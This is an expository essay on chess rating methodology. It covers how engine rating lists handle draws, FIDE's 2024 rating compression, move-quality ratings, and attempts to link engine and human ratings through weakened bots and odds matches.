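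The change is about as large as the formula implies. Raising $p$ from 27% to 51% multiplies small gaps by 1.507/1.273, or 1.18, and larger ones by somewhat less. Kaufman estimated from Vanthoor's examples that ratings had moved a little over 10% further from 3000. Rustic's expected rating went from 830 points below 3000 to 950 below, a gap 14% larger. Anyone charting Stockfish's progress on the blitz list would have seen a jump of about 50 points that month with no new version to explain it.

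Kaufman welcomed the change because it made the total spread similar to ordinary Elo's, but warned that the top would still be too compressed and the bottom too stretched. The May 2026 list fits that prediction. Stockfish 17.1 scored 62.2%, with 75% draws. The ordinary formula turns that score into a lead of 87 points over its average opponent, and the list has it 76 points ahead. An engine called NoC, rated 2463, scored 56.5% with only 17% draws. That would ordinarily be a lead of 45 points, and the list has 56. (Averaging the opponents makes both ordinary figures slightly too low, so it may explain part of NoC's difference, but it cannot explain Stockfish's.)

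Estimating $d$ from the games makes the rating scale depend on how often the engines in that collection draw, a drawback that a contributor to *Ordo vs. Bayeselo* had described in 2012. Ratings fit their own games better with an estimated value, but the default value keeps ratings from different collections on nearly the same scale. Estimating $d$ can also change the scale of a single list over time. If newer engines raise the draw rate between equally strong engines from 50% to 55%, every small gap on the list will widen by about 3%, including gaps between engines that nobody has tested for years.

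### The CEGT list and the Ordo program

A second group of volunteers, the Chess Engines Grand Tournament (CEGT), also started in 2005, according to the Chessprogramming wiki's *Engine Rating Lists*. It tests many of the same engines but now rates them with Ordo, which counts a draw as half a win, as ordinary Elo does. In *ELOStat, Ordo, and Bayeselo*, Hair checked how closely Ordo's ratings follow the Elo formula by finding the number that, in place of the formula's 400, best fit the results on a third engine list, IPON. The best fit was 398 for Ordo, with an uncertainty range that includes 400, and 364 for the older program Elostat.

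By 2023 the best engines were improving on the CEGT list but seemed to have stalled on the CCRL list. With $d$ at 97.3 and four games in five drawn, BayesElo gave a rating gap only about 70% as large as Ordo would have given for the same games. This could explain much of the disagreement, though the two groups also used different games and conditions.

Neither program is clearly right about draws. In 2012 Daniel Shawul tried three draw formulas on the games of both groups and found no significant difference in fit, though in *Ordo vs. Bayeselo* he had the formula that equates two draws with a win and a loss slightly ahead. Kaufman, who sat on the American federation's rating committee, concluded that nobody had a good enough reason to abandon the ordinary rule. That seems fair, since BayesElo's rule complicates the meaning of a rating and had not predicted results better. Still, it is uncomfortable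 that a huge number of games could not settle a choice that now changes gaps at the top by a fifth.

Using Ordo has not separated the best engines' ratings. Schüle (2026), in *CEGT*, gave Stockfish 18 a rating of 3612 in February 2026, a change of three points. Three weeks and 14,000 games later, Schüle reported that Reckless 0.9.0 also had 3612, 15 points above its previous version. Each rating had a margin of error of 11 points. By then CEGT had more than 2.1 million games.

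### Unbalanced openings

Ordo calculates ratings from game results, so frequent draws shrink the measured lead of a stronger engine. Suppose engine A wins three of every four games against B that aren't drawn. With no draws, A scores 75% and leads by 191 rating points. If 90% of the games are draws, A wins 7.5 games in 100, loses 2.5 and scores 52.5%, a lead of 17 points. Even if B never won, A would score only 55% at that draw rate and lead by 35 points. It takes roughly 160 games to detect the 17-point lead, compared with roughly a dozen for the 191-point lead.

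Testers can get more decisive games by starting from positions in which one side already has an advantage, ideally on the border between a win and a draw. Each pair of engines plays every position twice, swapping colours, so that neither benefits overall. Two equally good engines might each win with the better side, but a stronger engine will more often win with the better side and draw with the worse one. Suppose engine A wins 65% of its games with the better side and draws the rest, while engine B wins 35% of its games with the better side and draws the rest. A then scores 82.5% with the better side and 32.5% with the worse, an average of 57.5%, which is a lead of 53 rating points. These invented percentages show how two engines 17 points apart in ordinary openings could be 53 apart in unbalanced ones.

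The CCRL's lists contain something close to a real example. In double Fischer Random chess, the two sides' back rows are shuffled separately, so one side often starts with an advantage. Stockfish 17.1, which leads both lists, and five other engines appear in the same versions on the double Fischer Random list and the May 2026 blitz list.

| Engine | Points behind Stockfish 17.1 in blitz | Points behind in double Fischer Random |
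|---|---|---|
| PlentyChess 6.0.2 | 17 | 129 |
| Dragon 3.3 | 29 | 128 |
| Caissa 1.22 | 40 | 87 |
| Horsie 1.1 | 50 | 128 |
| Stash 37.0 | 365 | 542 |

For the first four engines, the gaps are two to eight times as large in the shuffled game. For Stash, which is much weaker and draws less often in blitz, the gap is only about one and a half times as large. Unbalanced starting positions may explain the larger gaps, but so may differences in hardware, since all the blitz entries except Stash ran on eight processors, or in how well engines cope with unfamiliar positions. The order also changes, with Caissa third of the five in blitz but well ahead of the other four in the shuffled game. If unbalanced starts only magnified differences that draws had hidden, the order would have stayed the same, apart from chance.

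A rating from unbalanced openings therefore measures something slightly different, namely how well an engine converts an advantage and defends a bad position, including positions that a strong player would never choose to enter. Testers can also widen or narrow the rating gaps by choosing other positions. A 50-point lead in such games still predicts the score from similar starts, but it gives little information about the score from the normal starting position, where nearly every game may be a draw.

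These openings also cause problems for BayesElo. In the 2024 discussion with Modern Times, Michel warned that the program does not handle them properly when engines replay each opening with colours reversed. Kaufman asked whether a much larger figure for White's advantage would fix this. A larger figure could help if every opening favoured White by the same amount. If some favour White more than others, or favour Black, no single figure will suit them all, and the program will miscalculate what a draw from each position is worth.

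### A draw rate that rises with strength

A more direct remedy for the squeezed scale is to let the draw rate depend on the players' strength. Shawul tried this in BayesElo by making $d$ increase linearly with the players' average rating. Shawul told Coulom that this improved the fit when it worked, but that the calculation often failed to converge on large collections of games.

Mark Glickman, a Harvard statistician, has since developed a full rating system on this principle for correspondence chess, where players have days or weeks for a move and can usually consult engines. About 95% of games between the top players end in draws. In *Rating competitors in games with strength-dependent tie probabilities*, Glickman (2025) examined 149,731 games from 2016 to 2022 between players rated exactly 50 points apart. The odds of a draw rose steadily with the players' average rating and levelled off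 slightly at the very top. The International Correspondence Chess Federation adopted Glickman's system in 2023, after finding that its Elo ratings barely moved among its best players.

In the model each player has a strength $\theta$, and the three possible results have probabilities in proportion to the following quantities (again leaving out White's advantage, which the model also allows to grow with strength):

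$$\text{A wins: } e^{\theta_A} \qquad \text{B wins: } e^{\theta_B} \qquad \text{draw: } e^{\beta_0 + (1+\beta_1)(\theta_A+\theta_B)/2}$$

$\beta_0$ sets how common draws are in general, and $\beta_1$ sets how quickly they become more common as the players get stronger. If $\beta_1$ is zero, a draw counts as half a win and half a loss, as in ordinary Elo. If $\beta_1$ is positive, a draw between two equal players raises both their ratings slightly, because draws are more typical of strong players, whereas ordinary Elo would leave both ratings unchanged.

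In a Bradley–Terry model, nobody's rating moves if the whole pool improves equally. In Glickman's model, with $\beta_0$ and $\beta_1$ held fixed, ratings would rise if the pool improved and drew more games, so the draw rate acts as a weak anchor for the level. But ratings would also rise without any improvement in play if draws became more common because organisers switched to quieter openings. Glickman tested the system on people assisted by engines, and an engine list would need its own parameter values. The CCRL was still using BayesElo in May 2026.

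### When two CCRL ratings can be compared

Comparisons are most reliable between two engines with similar ratings in the same edition of the same list, because the January 2024 change moved ratings without any change in play. The testers' time limits must be adjusted for differences between their computers, and a chain of well-matched opponents must connect the two engines. The draw parameter must also suit their part of the list. A single value estimated from all the games suits engines that draw about half their games against equals, but misstates the rating gaps between stronger or weaker engines.

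Some games also have to produce a winner, and if the best engines are getting close to perfect play, testers may have to use unbalanced openings to get one. Banks advises readers to check other rating lists too, which is a good way to catch a mistake in one group's clocks or formula. But CCRL and CEGT test largely the same engines against one another, so even perfect agreement between them would not show how much of a 100-point lead would remain against a different kind of opponent.

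## FIDE ratings and the test for inflation

Unlike the engine versions on the CCRL list, people improve, age and retire, so the pool behind a human rating list keeps changing. FIDE's first list, in 1971, had 592 players, all rated above 2200. Its December 2025 list had 528,064, according to Ghita's *Why chess ratings don't mean what they used to*. Chess players complained for decades that ratings had inflated, but more recently they have complained of deflation.

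### How points enter and leave

If everyone has the same K, a player who joins at 1500, climbs to 2200 and quits chess takes 700 points out of the pool, while one who joins at 1500, falls to 1300 and quits leaves 200 points behind. In the University at Buffalo seminar notes *CSE702 Week 3*, Regan admits to having left with more points than he brought.

Newcomers have a larger effect because so many of them join. Ghita gives the example of a Spanish adult rated 1900 who draws with an Indian junior rated 1500 but already playing at 1900 strength. FIDE's table gives the adult an expected score of 92%, so with a K of 20 the adult loses 0.42 × 20, or 8.4 points, for drawing with an equally strong player. The adult is now slightly underrated too, and will take points from later opponents.

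Juniors have a K of 40, so this one gains 16.8 points and the game adds 8.4 to the pool. When two juniors play each other, one gains only what the other loses, even if both are improving. Sonas (2023), in *Compression and Calculation Improvements*, quotes Douglas Bryson, an international master, who says the Scottish federation avoids this by adding points to a junior's rating before calculating the opponent's expected score, so two juniors rated 1000 who draw both go up.

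Such bonuses can raise ratings too far. The New Zealand Chess Federation (NZCF) set the threshold for its bonus points too low, and 76% of its top 50 players had national ratings 100 points above their FIDE ratings. With a higher threshold the share is 4%, according to NZCF's *Rating news period 4 2025*. The federation could detect the inflation because the same players also had FIDE ratings, which come from a separate pool.

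Special rules can also take points away. FIDE's rule that any rating gap above 400 points counts as 400 keeps a favourite's expected score from rising above 92%. In January 2022 FIDE limited this protection to one game per tournament. In *Repairing the FIDE Standard Elo rating system*, Smerdon (2023) counts about 24,000 players who lost points as a result. FIDE later restored the full rule, then withdrew it in October 2025 for the 70 or so grandmasters rated 2650 and above, to stop them collecting points from weak opponents. In *Why FIDE dropped the 400 point rule*, Friedel (2025) reports Jeff Sonas's estimate that strong grandmasters typically score about 12.5 out of 13 against players below 2000, a result that gains 5 points for a grandmaster rated just under 2650 but loses 5 for one rated just over.

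Finally, ratings in an isolated part of a pool can drift on their own, as Levanzov suspected of juniors in Kazakhstan and Australia. In 1986 Arpad Elo reported that women's ratings had drifted down because women mostly played one another, and FIDE gave 100 points to every active woman except Susan Polgar, who had played many more men. Ghita finds a similar mismatch between countries today. More than 80% of FIDE-rated games in 2025 were between players of the same federation. In nearly 200,000 games between federations, Vietnamese players performed 101 points above their ratings, and Austrian and Swiss players performed 64 points below theirs. On these figures, a Vietnamese player rated 1900 would be about 165 points stronger than an Austrian with the same rating, though players who travel may not be typical of those who don't.

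### Sonas's diagnosis

In 2023 FIDE asked Sonas to check its rating system. The final report, *Compression and Calculation Improvements* (Sonas, 2024), starts by comparing actual scores with those predicted by the Elo formula. Over the previous five years, players rated 200 points above their opponents had scored 68%, but the formula predicts 76%. By that formula, a score of 68% corresponds to a lead of only 131 points.

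The gap was worst among weaker players. Against opponents rated about 1400, players rated near 1000 were expected to score 8% but scored 19%, as a player rated 1144 would. Players rated near 2000 scored as a player rated 1731 would against the same opponents. A 1,000-point difference in rating therefore corresponded to a 587-point difference in performance, and results against opponents rated 1800 were similar. Sonas concluded that the real differences between 1000 and 2000 were about 60% of the published ones. This is the same scale stretch that Tomic had suspected in the Swedish computer list, but with a different cause.

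Sonas blames the formula that sets a new player's first rating. From 2010 to 2013, players who started in the 1100s gained an average of 22 points in their first 15 games, so their first ratings had been too low, while players who started above 2000 lost points, so theirs had been too high. The two errors roughly cancelled, because 46% of newcomers started between 1600 and 1899, with plenty of others above and below that range. Then FIDE lowered its minimum rating to 1000 and made it easier to get a rating. By the second half of the decade, the most common starting ratings were between 1000 and 1199, and these players took points from their opponents. Sonas calls the result a "deflation engine". Ratings fell fastest at the bottom, where the newcomers played, and the losses spread upwards only slowly, so the gap between high and low ratings widened.

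Bartłomiej Macieja, a Polish grandmaster, objected that favourites would score below the formula's prediction even in a healthy system, because juniors improve, old players decline, and juniors usually have the lower rating. Sonas then found that players aged 20 to 38 had been stable from 2015 to 2021, with expected and actual scores both at 55.2%. Restricting the comparison to that age group removes most of the bias, and Sonas maintained that ratings were too spread out at every age.

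Part of the shortfall comes from uncertainty in the ratings rather than from drift. A rating is an estimate, and the higher-rated of two players is a little more likely to have been lucky so far. Regan points out in *Should These Quantities Be Linear?* (2023) that Glickman's work on rating uncertainty predicts a small shortfall of this kind in any Elo system, about as large as the one left over in Sonas's simulations of 2017–2019.

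### The compression of March 2024

Sonas proposed to squeeze the ratings from 1000 to 2000 into the range from 1400 to 2000. Everyone below 2000 would move 40% of the way up to it:

$$R_{\text{new}} = R_{\text{old}} + 0.4\,(2000 - R_{\text{old}})$$

A player rated 1000 goes to 1400, one rated 1500 to 1700, and one rated 1990 to 1994. Unlike SSDF's uniform cut in 2000, this correction changes the gaps between ratings.

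To keep the stretch from coming back, Sonas also wanted to add two imaginary draws against 1800-rated opponents to every newcomer's results. These draws act as a prior, like the one in Coulom's program, and pull extreme first ratings towards the middle. Sonas had suggested this about a dozen years earlier with 1600-rated opponents, but FIDE's rating commission found the number too arbitrary. The package also raised the minimum rating to 1400, capped first ratings at 2200 and restored the full 400-point rule.

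FIDE adopted these changes in December 2023, and they took effect on March 1, 2024. They raised the ratings of about 350,000 players, as Chess.com reported in *FIDE adds rating points to more than 300,000 players*. They added roughly 70 million points to the system, while Sonas estimated the accumulated deflation at 110 million. When he re-ran the games of 2022 and 2023 with compressed ratings, the favourites' shortfall against their expected scores shrank by about two-thirds. The rest remained mainly because the compression did not change ratings above 2000, which had also stretched, though less.

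According to Ghita, players under 18 have since been gaining points more slowly, which suggests that newcomers start closer to their real strength. The differences between countries persist. The compression could not have removed them, because it treated players rated 1500 in Hanoi and in Vienna alike.

### Why results cannot settle the matter

Sonas also cited the number of players rated 2200 or more as evidence of deflation. It was between 20,000 and 21,000 every January from 2010 to 2024, while the number of lower-rated players grew enormously. Sonas found it hard to believe that almost none of the new juniors had become masters.

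In 2011, *Understanding Distributions of Chess Performances*, by Regan, Macieja and Haworth, had treated the same flat number quite differently. The paper fitted a logistic curve to the number of players rated above 2200. Biologists use this curve for animal populations with limited food, because it rises quickly and then levels off, in this case at about 22,250 players. The paper predicted little further growth, and it was right. But the count alone doesn't show whether growth stopped because chess had run out of potential masters or because the number of strong players kept rising while deflation held their ratings down.

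Anatoly Karpov led the FIDE rating list in 1981 with 2695, and thirty years later 45 players had 2700 or more. Either those 45 played at least as well as Karpov, or ratings had inflated and the same number now represented weaker play. Ratings alone can't settle this, because they depend only on results between players active at the same time, and Karpov at his peak never met most of the 45. But the moves are on record, so researchers can compare the quality of play directly.

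### Rating the moves

Regan calls his measure an Intrinsic Performance Rating, or IPR. A player may play only 50 serious games in a year, but those games contain about 1,500 decisions that a strong engine can check.

*Intrinsic Chess Ratings* (Regan and Haworth, 2011) describes the first steps. The engine Rybka 3, the strongest on the CCRL list from 2007 to 2010, searches each position to a reported depth of 13 half-moves and gives every reasonable move a value in pawns. Regan and Haworth skip the first eight turns, repeated positions and positions where one side is more than three pawns ahead. They need values for the alternatives as well as the move played because a position with one outstanding move is easier than one with several good-looking moves. If five moves are about equally good, even a strong player will choose the engine's top-rated move only about a fifth of the time.

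Next they shrink the differences in lopsided positions. Players make errors almost twice as large when they are half a pawn ahead as when the position is level, and it would be strange if they had really become half as good. If the best move is worth $v_0$ pawns and another move $v_i$, the scaled difference is

$$\delta_i = \int_{v_i}^{v_0} \frac{dz}{1+|z|}$$

Losing a fifth of a pawn counts as 0.18 in a level position and 0.11 when the player is a pawn ahead.

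The model then gives the probability that a player will choose each move:

$$p_i = p_0^{\,\exp\left((\delta_i/s)^c\right)}, \qquad \sum_i p_i = 1$$

Here $p_0$ is the probability of the best move. The parameter $s$, sensitivity, is smaller for players who notice small differences, and $c$, consistency, is larger for players who rarely choose a really bad move. Regan and Haworth fitted the model to thousands of moves from games in which both players had ratings close to 2700, to 2600, and so on down to 1600. The fit gives $s = 0.078$ and $c = 0.503$ for players rated 2700, and $s = 0.165$ and $c = 0.431$ for players rated 1600. With these values, if a position has only two legal moves, one that keeps the game level and one that loses 0.65 of a pawn, the 2700 player would find the right move 86% of the time and the 1600 player 76%.

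Two parameters do not make a rating, and players face positions of different difficulty. So Regan, Macieja and Haworth had the model, with the fitted $s$ and $c$, "play" through one fixed set of positions and calculated its expected average error, AE. (World championship games from 2005 to 2007 were enough for this.) Players rated 2700 in 2006–2009 came out at 0.0572, those rated 2600 at 0.0624 and those rated 2200 at 0.0883. A straight line through six such points gives

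$$\text{IPR} = 3571 - 15413 \times \text{AE}$$

For an AE of 0.0572 the product is 882, and the IPR is 2689. It misses 2700 by 11 points because the line does not pass exactly through every point. (An AE of zero would give 3571, the rating of perfect play by Rybka's standard.)

Any other player, from any period, can be rated the same way, by fitting $s$ and $c$ to that player's moves, calculating the AE on the fixed positions and converting it to an IPR. The calculation does not use the opponents' ratings. The model also gives a margin of error, which Regan widens by 40% because early tests showed it was too narrow.

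### Ratings from 1976 to 2009

If ratings had inflated, a player rated 2500 in the 1970s would have made better moves than one rated 2500 in 2006–2009. Regan and colleagues fitted the line only to the later games, so inflation would appear as higher numbers in the table's earlier columns.

| Official rating | IPR, 1976–79 | IPR, 1991–94 | IPR, 2006–09 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2700 | – | 2630 | 2690 |
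| 2600 | 2647 | 2639 | 2611 |
| 2500 | 2559 | 2482 | 2510 |
| 2400 | 2397 | 2396 | 2422 |
| 2300 | 2277 | 2237 | 2293 |
| 2200 | – | 2169 | 2213 |

On average the 1970s figures are 11 points higher than the later ones at the same rating, and the 1990s figures are 31 points lower. Each entry has a margin of roughly 40 to 60 points, so neither difference means much. The 2500 and 2600 rows are consistent with some mild inflation among grandmasters since the 1970s, but not with the 150 points commonly alleged. Regan (2012), in *Intrinsic Ratings Compendium*, adds the world championship matches from 1972 to 2010. The players' ratings averaged 2734, and their 20,934 moves gave an IPR of 2735, with a margin of about 32.

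A sceptic could say that today's players merely know more, having learned openings and standard plans from computers. Regan and colleagues answer that they care about the quality of the moves, wherever the player learned them. That answer is fair if the moves really are better. But if training with engines also taught people to prefer moves that engines happen to like, modern games would look better than they are, and the test could miss some inflation.

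An IPR from a single event can be very misleading. Karpov and Garry Kasparov were both rated about 2710 when they played their 1984 match, but their combined IPR for games 10 to 29 was 3002, with a range of 2892 to 3111. Nearly all of those games were draws. Regan concedes that an IPR measures accuracy more than the problems a player sets for the opponent, and two cautious players can be very accurate.

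### Frozen ratings and fast-growing juniors

The pandemic stopped most official games for over a year, but young players kept studying and playing online. Regan noticed because he screens tournaments for cheating, and a junior whose rating is far too low looks like a cheater. His *Pandemic Lag* (2021) describes a rough correction that adds 15 rating points for every month since April 2020, or 25 for children born in 2008 or later, with less for players already above 2000. At the 2021 US junior women's championship, the average official rating was 2101. The correction raised it to 2300, and the players' moves gave an IPR of 2337, with a margin of about 80.

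Regan expected the official ratings to take years to catch up, because people play few rated games and each one changes a rating only a little. In July 2023 Velpula Sarayu, an Indian teenager rated 1845, beat several strong players at a tournament in Spain, and some onlookers quietly suggested she was cheating. Regan's correction gave her a rating of 2398, and on that estimate each of her master-level opponents lost about 5 points just by playing her. A variant that allows for slower average gains among teenage girls gives 2224, so the figure for one person is very rough. The correction was more accurate on average. At two large opens that month, average corrections of well over 200 points brought the ratings within 6 and 25 points of the IPRs. In *Interview with Ken Regan* (Krunic, 2024), Regan later spoke of young players improving by 500 to 1,000 points while their ratings were frozen.

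Regan wanted to go further than Sonas and reset the entire rating list using the quality of players' moves. A reader of his blog objected that human ratings should come only from games between humans. Regan replied that the moves would set only the starting values, and that game results would determine all later changes. FIDE did not take up the idea.

But move quality provided a separate check on the compression. For 2010–2019, Regan plotted how often players chose the engine's first move against their ratings. The graph was straight above 2000 and bent below it, and Sonas's formula straightened it almost perfectly. Average error, however, was already close to linear without any correction, and the full compression bent it. Compression to 1300 fit the error data better. These results support some compression but don't establish how much. The argument also assumes that both measures should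 change linearly with rating, which Regan presents as an open question.

After March 2024 the plots stayed slightly curved for a while, possibly because FIDE had raised the weakest players' ratings too far. By January 2025, in a smaller sample, the plots of both measures were straight, and Regan called the correction "in good order" in the University at Buffalo's *CSE702 Week 2+*. He still thought the 1400 minimum was too high, because some players make larger errors than that rating implies, and he wanted ratings to be able to fall to 1200 or lower.

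It is less clear whether deflation has reached the top players. In May 2026 Magnus Carlsen was the only player above 2800, and ChessBase's *FIDE ratings May 2026* (2026) mentions talk of "Elo deflation" among the elite. Hikaru Nakamura had just dropped below 2800 by losing 18 points in one tournament, which may only mean he played badly. Regan noted in slides from August 2025, the University at Buffalo's *A Statistical Spectroscope for Fair Play and Growing Minds*, that the elite now regularly reach IPRs of 2800 or more. Deflation would produce this combination of few ratings above 2800 and frequent IPRs at that level, but so would a few very accurate, quiet tournaments.

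### Can a weaker engine judge world champions?

Before Regan, the computer scientists Matej Guid and Ivan Bratko had used an engine to compare world champions who never met. In 2006 they used Hyatt's program Crafty to analyze games from world championship matches, searching 12 half-moves deep, and measured how much worse each champion's moves were than Crafty's choices. José Raúl Capablanca, champion in the 1920s, scored best.

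Many chess players objected that Crafty was weaker than the people it was grading. Regan and Haworth agreed. They also complained that the search was shallow and that Guid and Bratko had evaluated only Crafty's choice and the move played, losing the information in the other moves.

Guid and Bratko, with Aritz Pérez, defended the analysis in 2008, arguing that a stronger program, a deeper search or more positions would probably not reverse the order of two champions whose scores clearly differed. They and others have since repeated it with better engines, including Rybka 3.

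A weak judge can still rank players correctly. Suppose every position offers two moves and the judge prefers the better one 70% of the time. A player who finds the better move in 90% of positions will agree with the judge in 66% of them (0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3), and a player who finds it in 80% will agree in 62%. The gap shrinks from ten percentage points to four, but the order is right, and with enough moves the gap will exceed the sampling noise. This holds only if the judge's mistakes are independent of the players'. A copy of the judge would agree with it every time and rank above a perfect player, who would agree only 70% of the time.

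Regan's method has the same weakness. Regan and Haworth, relying on an estimate by Kaufman, thought that Rybka 3 would play at only about 2650 to 2700 at their search depth. Fitting the model to players of known rating corrects for the shrinking, because it converts the error Rybka measures into the right number of points, but it cannot correct for mistakes that Rybka and the player share. Regan says that for engines the IPR "is really measuring similarity to RYBKA 3", and that any figure above 2900 relies on the argument Guid and Bratko made for Crafty.

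### Where the measure stops

Regan used the method on the main matches between people and computers. The table gives some of the results, with margins of two standard deviations, alongside figures for engines in the World Computer Chess Championship.

| Year | Player | IPR | Moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | Deep Blue, against Kasparov | 2850 ± 190 | 205 |
| 1997 | Kasparov, against Deep Blue | 2585 ± 260 | 205 |
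| 2005 | Hydra, against Michael Adams | 3160 ± 115 | 210 |
| 2005 | Adams, against Hydra | 2825 ± 175 | 208 |
| 2006 | Deep Fritz, against Vladimir Kramnik | 2985 ± 160 | 208 |
| 2006 | Kramnik, against Deep Fritz | 2740 ± 265 | 208 |
| 2011 | Engines placed second to fifth | 3035 ± 65 | 1,418 |
| 2013 | Engines placed second to fifth | 3095 ± 55 | 1,615 |
| 2015 | Engines placed second to fifth | 3035 ± 50 | 1,668 |

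A six-game match is too short to give a precise IPR, even though the rating is calculated from every move. The ranges for Deep Blue and Kasparov overlap by almost 200 points. In 1989 the chess machine HiTech had an IPR of 3085 against one grandmaster and 2445 in that year's computer championship, each with a margin of error of around 300 points.

Using more moves solves that problem but reveals another. The championship figures are based on well over a thousand moves each, and they show no progress between 2011 and 2015. Jonny, which won in 2015, got 2970, lower than Hydra's figure from ten years earlier, even though engines had improved greatly in that decade by every rating list. Regan thinks the measure probably loses resolution somewhere between 3000 and 3100, because an engine stronger than Rybka sometimes rejects Rybka's move for a better one, and the method counts that as an error.

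A stronger judge raises the limit a little. Regan puts the limit at about 3100 for Stockfish 16 at the settings he uses on human games, well above any person's rating. Giving the judge more time would raise it further, and a long search by Stockfish can find mistakes in Stockfish's own quick games. But no better judge is available for the best engine when it searches for as long as it can, and anyone who has one AI model grade another of equal ability faces the same difficulty.

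## Games at odds and shared opponents as links between humans and engines

Regan's move-quality ratings stop separating engines at about 3100, so they can't be used to check a rating of 3600. Testers can still use game results to link the strongest engines to humans, despite the gap in strength. They have used weakened engines, which can play both humans and stronger engines, and handicaps, with the engine starting a pawn or a piece down. Both methods give a superhuman engine a rating on the human scale, but that rating can vary by hundreds of points depending on the assumptions.

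### Weakened engines on Lichess

The Computer Chess Index (2026), or CCI, rates engines by controlled matches between them. To relate its numbers to a scale people know, it also runs 13 bots on Lichess, where humans and bots share a rating system. They range from a program that plays random moves to Stockfish 18, which appears at three different strengths. A straight line through the results gives

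$$\text{Lichess} \approx \frac{\text{CCI}}{1.8225} + 987$$

so 182 points on the CCI correspond to 100 on Lichess. The table compares the line with some of the blitz ratings.

| Bot | CCI | Lichess | Lichess rating predicted by the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random mover | 0 | 446 | 987 |
| Stockfish 18, weakest setting | 1427 | 1685 | 1770 |
| Zeppelin 1.4.0 | 2217 | 1961 | 2203 |
| Sykora 0.2.1 | 2484 | 2521 | 2350 |
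| Anodos 1.3.0 | 2547 | 2311 | 2385 |
| Stockfish 18, middle setting | 3083 | 2628 | 2679 |
| Stockfish 18, strongest setting | 3582 | 2981 | 2952 |

Individual bots can be far from the line. Sykora is 63 points below Anodos on the CCI and 210 above it on Lichess. The ratio of CCI differences to Lichess differences also varies along the scale, from 1.76 between the weakest and middle Stockfish settings to 1.41 between the middle and strongest. The Computer Chess Index advises caution and has not yet used the line to calibrate its ratings.

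Lichess is also an odd place to look for a human scale. According to Burgos Sánchez, in *Is Lichess Elo system OK?*, humans start there at 1500 and bots at 2000, so each new bot adds more points to the pool than a new human does. On the other hand, a forum member told Kaufman (2021), in *Lichess Blitz rating to FIDE rating*, that bots were badly underrated because copies of Stockfish kept beating them. The member cited Zahak, an engine that had beaten every human it played when its CCRL rating was about 2100. A bot rated near 3000 also has few humans of its own strength to play, so the upper part of the line probably depends mostly on games between bots. If so, it compares two engine pools and gives little information about human strength.

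### What 800 points become

Using a different method, Kai Laskos (2020), in *Vintage .... Rating List Winboard from June 1999 (16:42)*, estimated a smaller ratio, with rating differences on engine lists about 1.5 times the human ones for engines rated between 2600 and 3500. Laskos based the estimate on the old Swedish corrections and some games at small handicaps, and called it a "reasonable hunch" without proof.

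Suppose that an engine list and the human scale agree at 2700, and that an engine has a rating of 3500 on the list. The table shows what its 800-point lead over a human rated 2700 becomes. (The last row is in Lichess points, which are not quite the same as FIDE points.)

| Stretch | Gap on the human scale | Human's expected points in 100 games |
|---|---|---|
| None | 800 | 1.0 |
| 1.5, from Laskos | 533 | 4.4 |
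| 1.8225, from the CCI | 439 | 7.4 |

For an engine 100 points above the link, the ratios of 1.5 and 1.8225 give ratings only 12 points apart, but at 800 points above the link the ratings are 94 points apart. Each further conversion has its own ratio, and the errors multiply. If gaps become 10% too large in the step from an engine list to Lichess and again in the step from Lichess to FIDE, the final gap is 21% too large.

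A single ratio may not exist. *How Chessiverse Bot Ratings Work* (Pettersson, 2025) describes how a chess site calibrated more than 600 bots by having four of them earn ratings on Lichess, and warns that conversions between rating pools fail at the extremes. Even between Lichess and Chess.com, whose pools are both largely human, the gap isn't constant. Most players' Lichess ratings are 200 to 300 points higher than their Chess.com ratings, but the two are about equal at 2100, and above that the order reverses. The international master Eric Rosen had 2859 on Chess.com and 2581 on Lichess, so adding the usual 250 points to his Chess.com rating would have overestimated his Lichess rating by more than 500.

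Engine ratings show a similar reversal. Laskos thought that a CCRL rating of 2600 was about right in FIDE terms, but that Micro-Max, a tiny engine with a CCRL rating of 1900, deserved no more than 1500 against people. It always played the same moves in the same position, so Laskos could win by repeating an earlier game. Kaufman calculated from Laskos's figures that 300 points on the engine list would equal about 500 human points in the low and middle 2000s, whereas gaps are usually larger on the engine list than on the human scale.

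Kaufman had long assumed that rating differences between engines were too large at every level, but now doubted it. The old FIDE list, which began at 2200, might have made the differences between human ratings too small, and the mismatch might have disappeared once FIDE admitted weaker players. Above 2800 no comparison was possible, because no human rated much higher had ever played a recorded game against an engine. Laskos conceded that he had no proof but kept the factor of 1.5. Kaufman's objection seems right to me as a description of the evidence, since the ratio is least certain at the high ratings where people need it.

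A few hundred serious games between top grandmasters and one engine would be enough to distinguish an expected score of 4.4% from one of 7.4%, but the grandmasters would not much enjoy losing 19 games out of 20. In Lichess' *GM Andrew Tang defends humanity against Leela Chess Zero*, Tang scored 4 points out of 44 against an early version of the engine that later led the final Swedish list as Lc0. That score implies a gap of 400 rating points. One more win in place of a loss would have reduced the gap to 357.

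### Giving up a pawn or a knight

A handicap can make games between humans and engines close. If an engine playing without one knight scores 50% against players rated 2000, and a knight is worth 1,400 rating points, the engine should be rated 3400. The idea is older than Elo ratings. The *Elo Win Probability Calculator* explains that mid-19th-century players described an amateur's strength by the odds needed against a master. The table lists some odds matches between engines and people.

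| Year | Engine | Opponent | Engine gives up | Score, engine first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | Rybka | Roman Dzindzichashvili | Pawn and first move | 4–4 |
| 2008 | Rybka | John Meyer | Knight | 0–4 |
| 2016 | Komodo | Hikaru Nakamura | Various small handicaps | 2.5–1.5 |
| 2018 | Komodo | Maxime Vachier-Lagrave | Various handicaps | 4.5–1.5 |
| 2020 | Komodo | David Smerdon | Knight | 1–5 |
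| March 2024 | Leela | David Navara | Knight | 3–7 |
| 2024 | Leela | Aleksandr Lenderman | Knight | 15–3 |
| December 2024 | Leela | Awonder Liang | Knight | 9.5–4.5 |
| 2025 | Leela | Hikaru Nakamura | Knight | 14–2 |
| 2025 | Leela | Hikaru Nakamura | Rook | 9.5–4.5 |
| 2026 | Leela | Jeffery Xiong | Queen for a knight | 14–20 |

All these opponents are grandmasters except Meyer, who held the lower title of FIDE Master. The time limits vary widely, and most of Leela's matches were blitz, with about three minutes per player.

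Converting scores from games at odds into a rating requires knowing how many rating points a handicap, such as a knight, is worth. In *Some handicap results and conclusions*, Kaufman had Komodo, an engine he co-wrote, play itself about 400 times at each of five handicaps. He also used Komodo to evaluate each starting position in pawns, and found that multiplying the evaluation by 440 came fairly close to the measured rating loss.

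| Handicap | Points lost in the games | Evaluation × 440 |
|---|---|---|
| White's f-pawn | 390 | 440 |
| Rook for the opponent's knight | 619 | 598 |
| Black's f-pawn | 668 | 638 |
| White's c- and f-pawns | 831 | 779 |
| Black's f-pawn, plus an extra move for White | 931 | 1,012 |
| Knight | not played | 1,461 |

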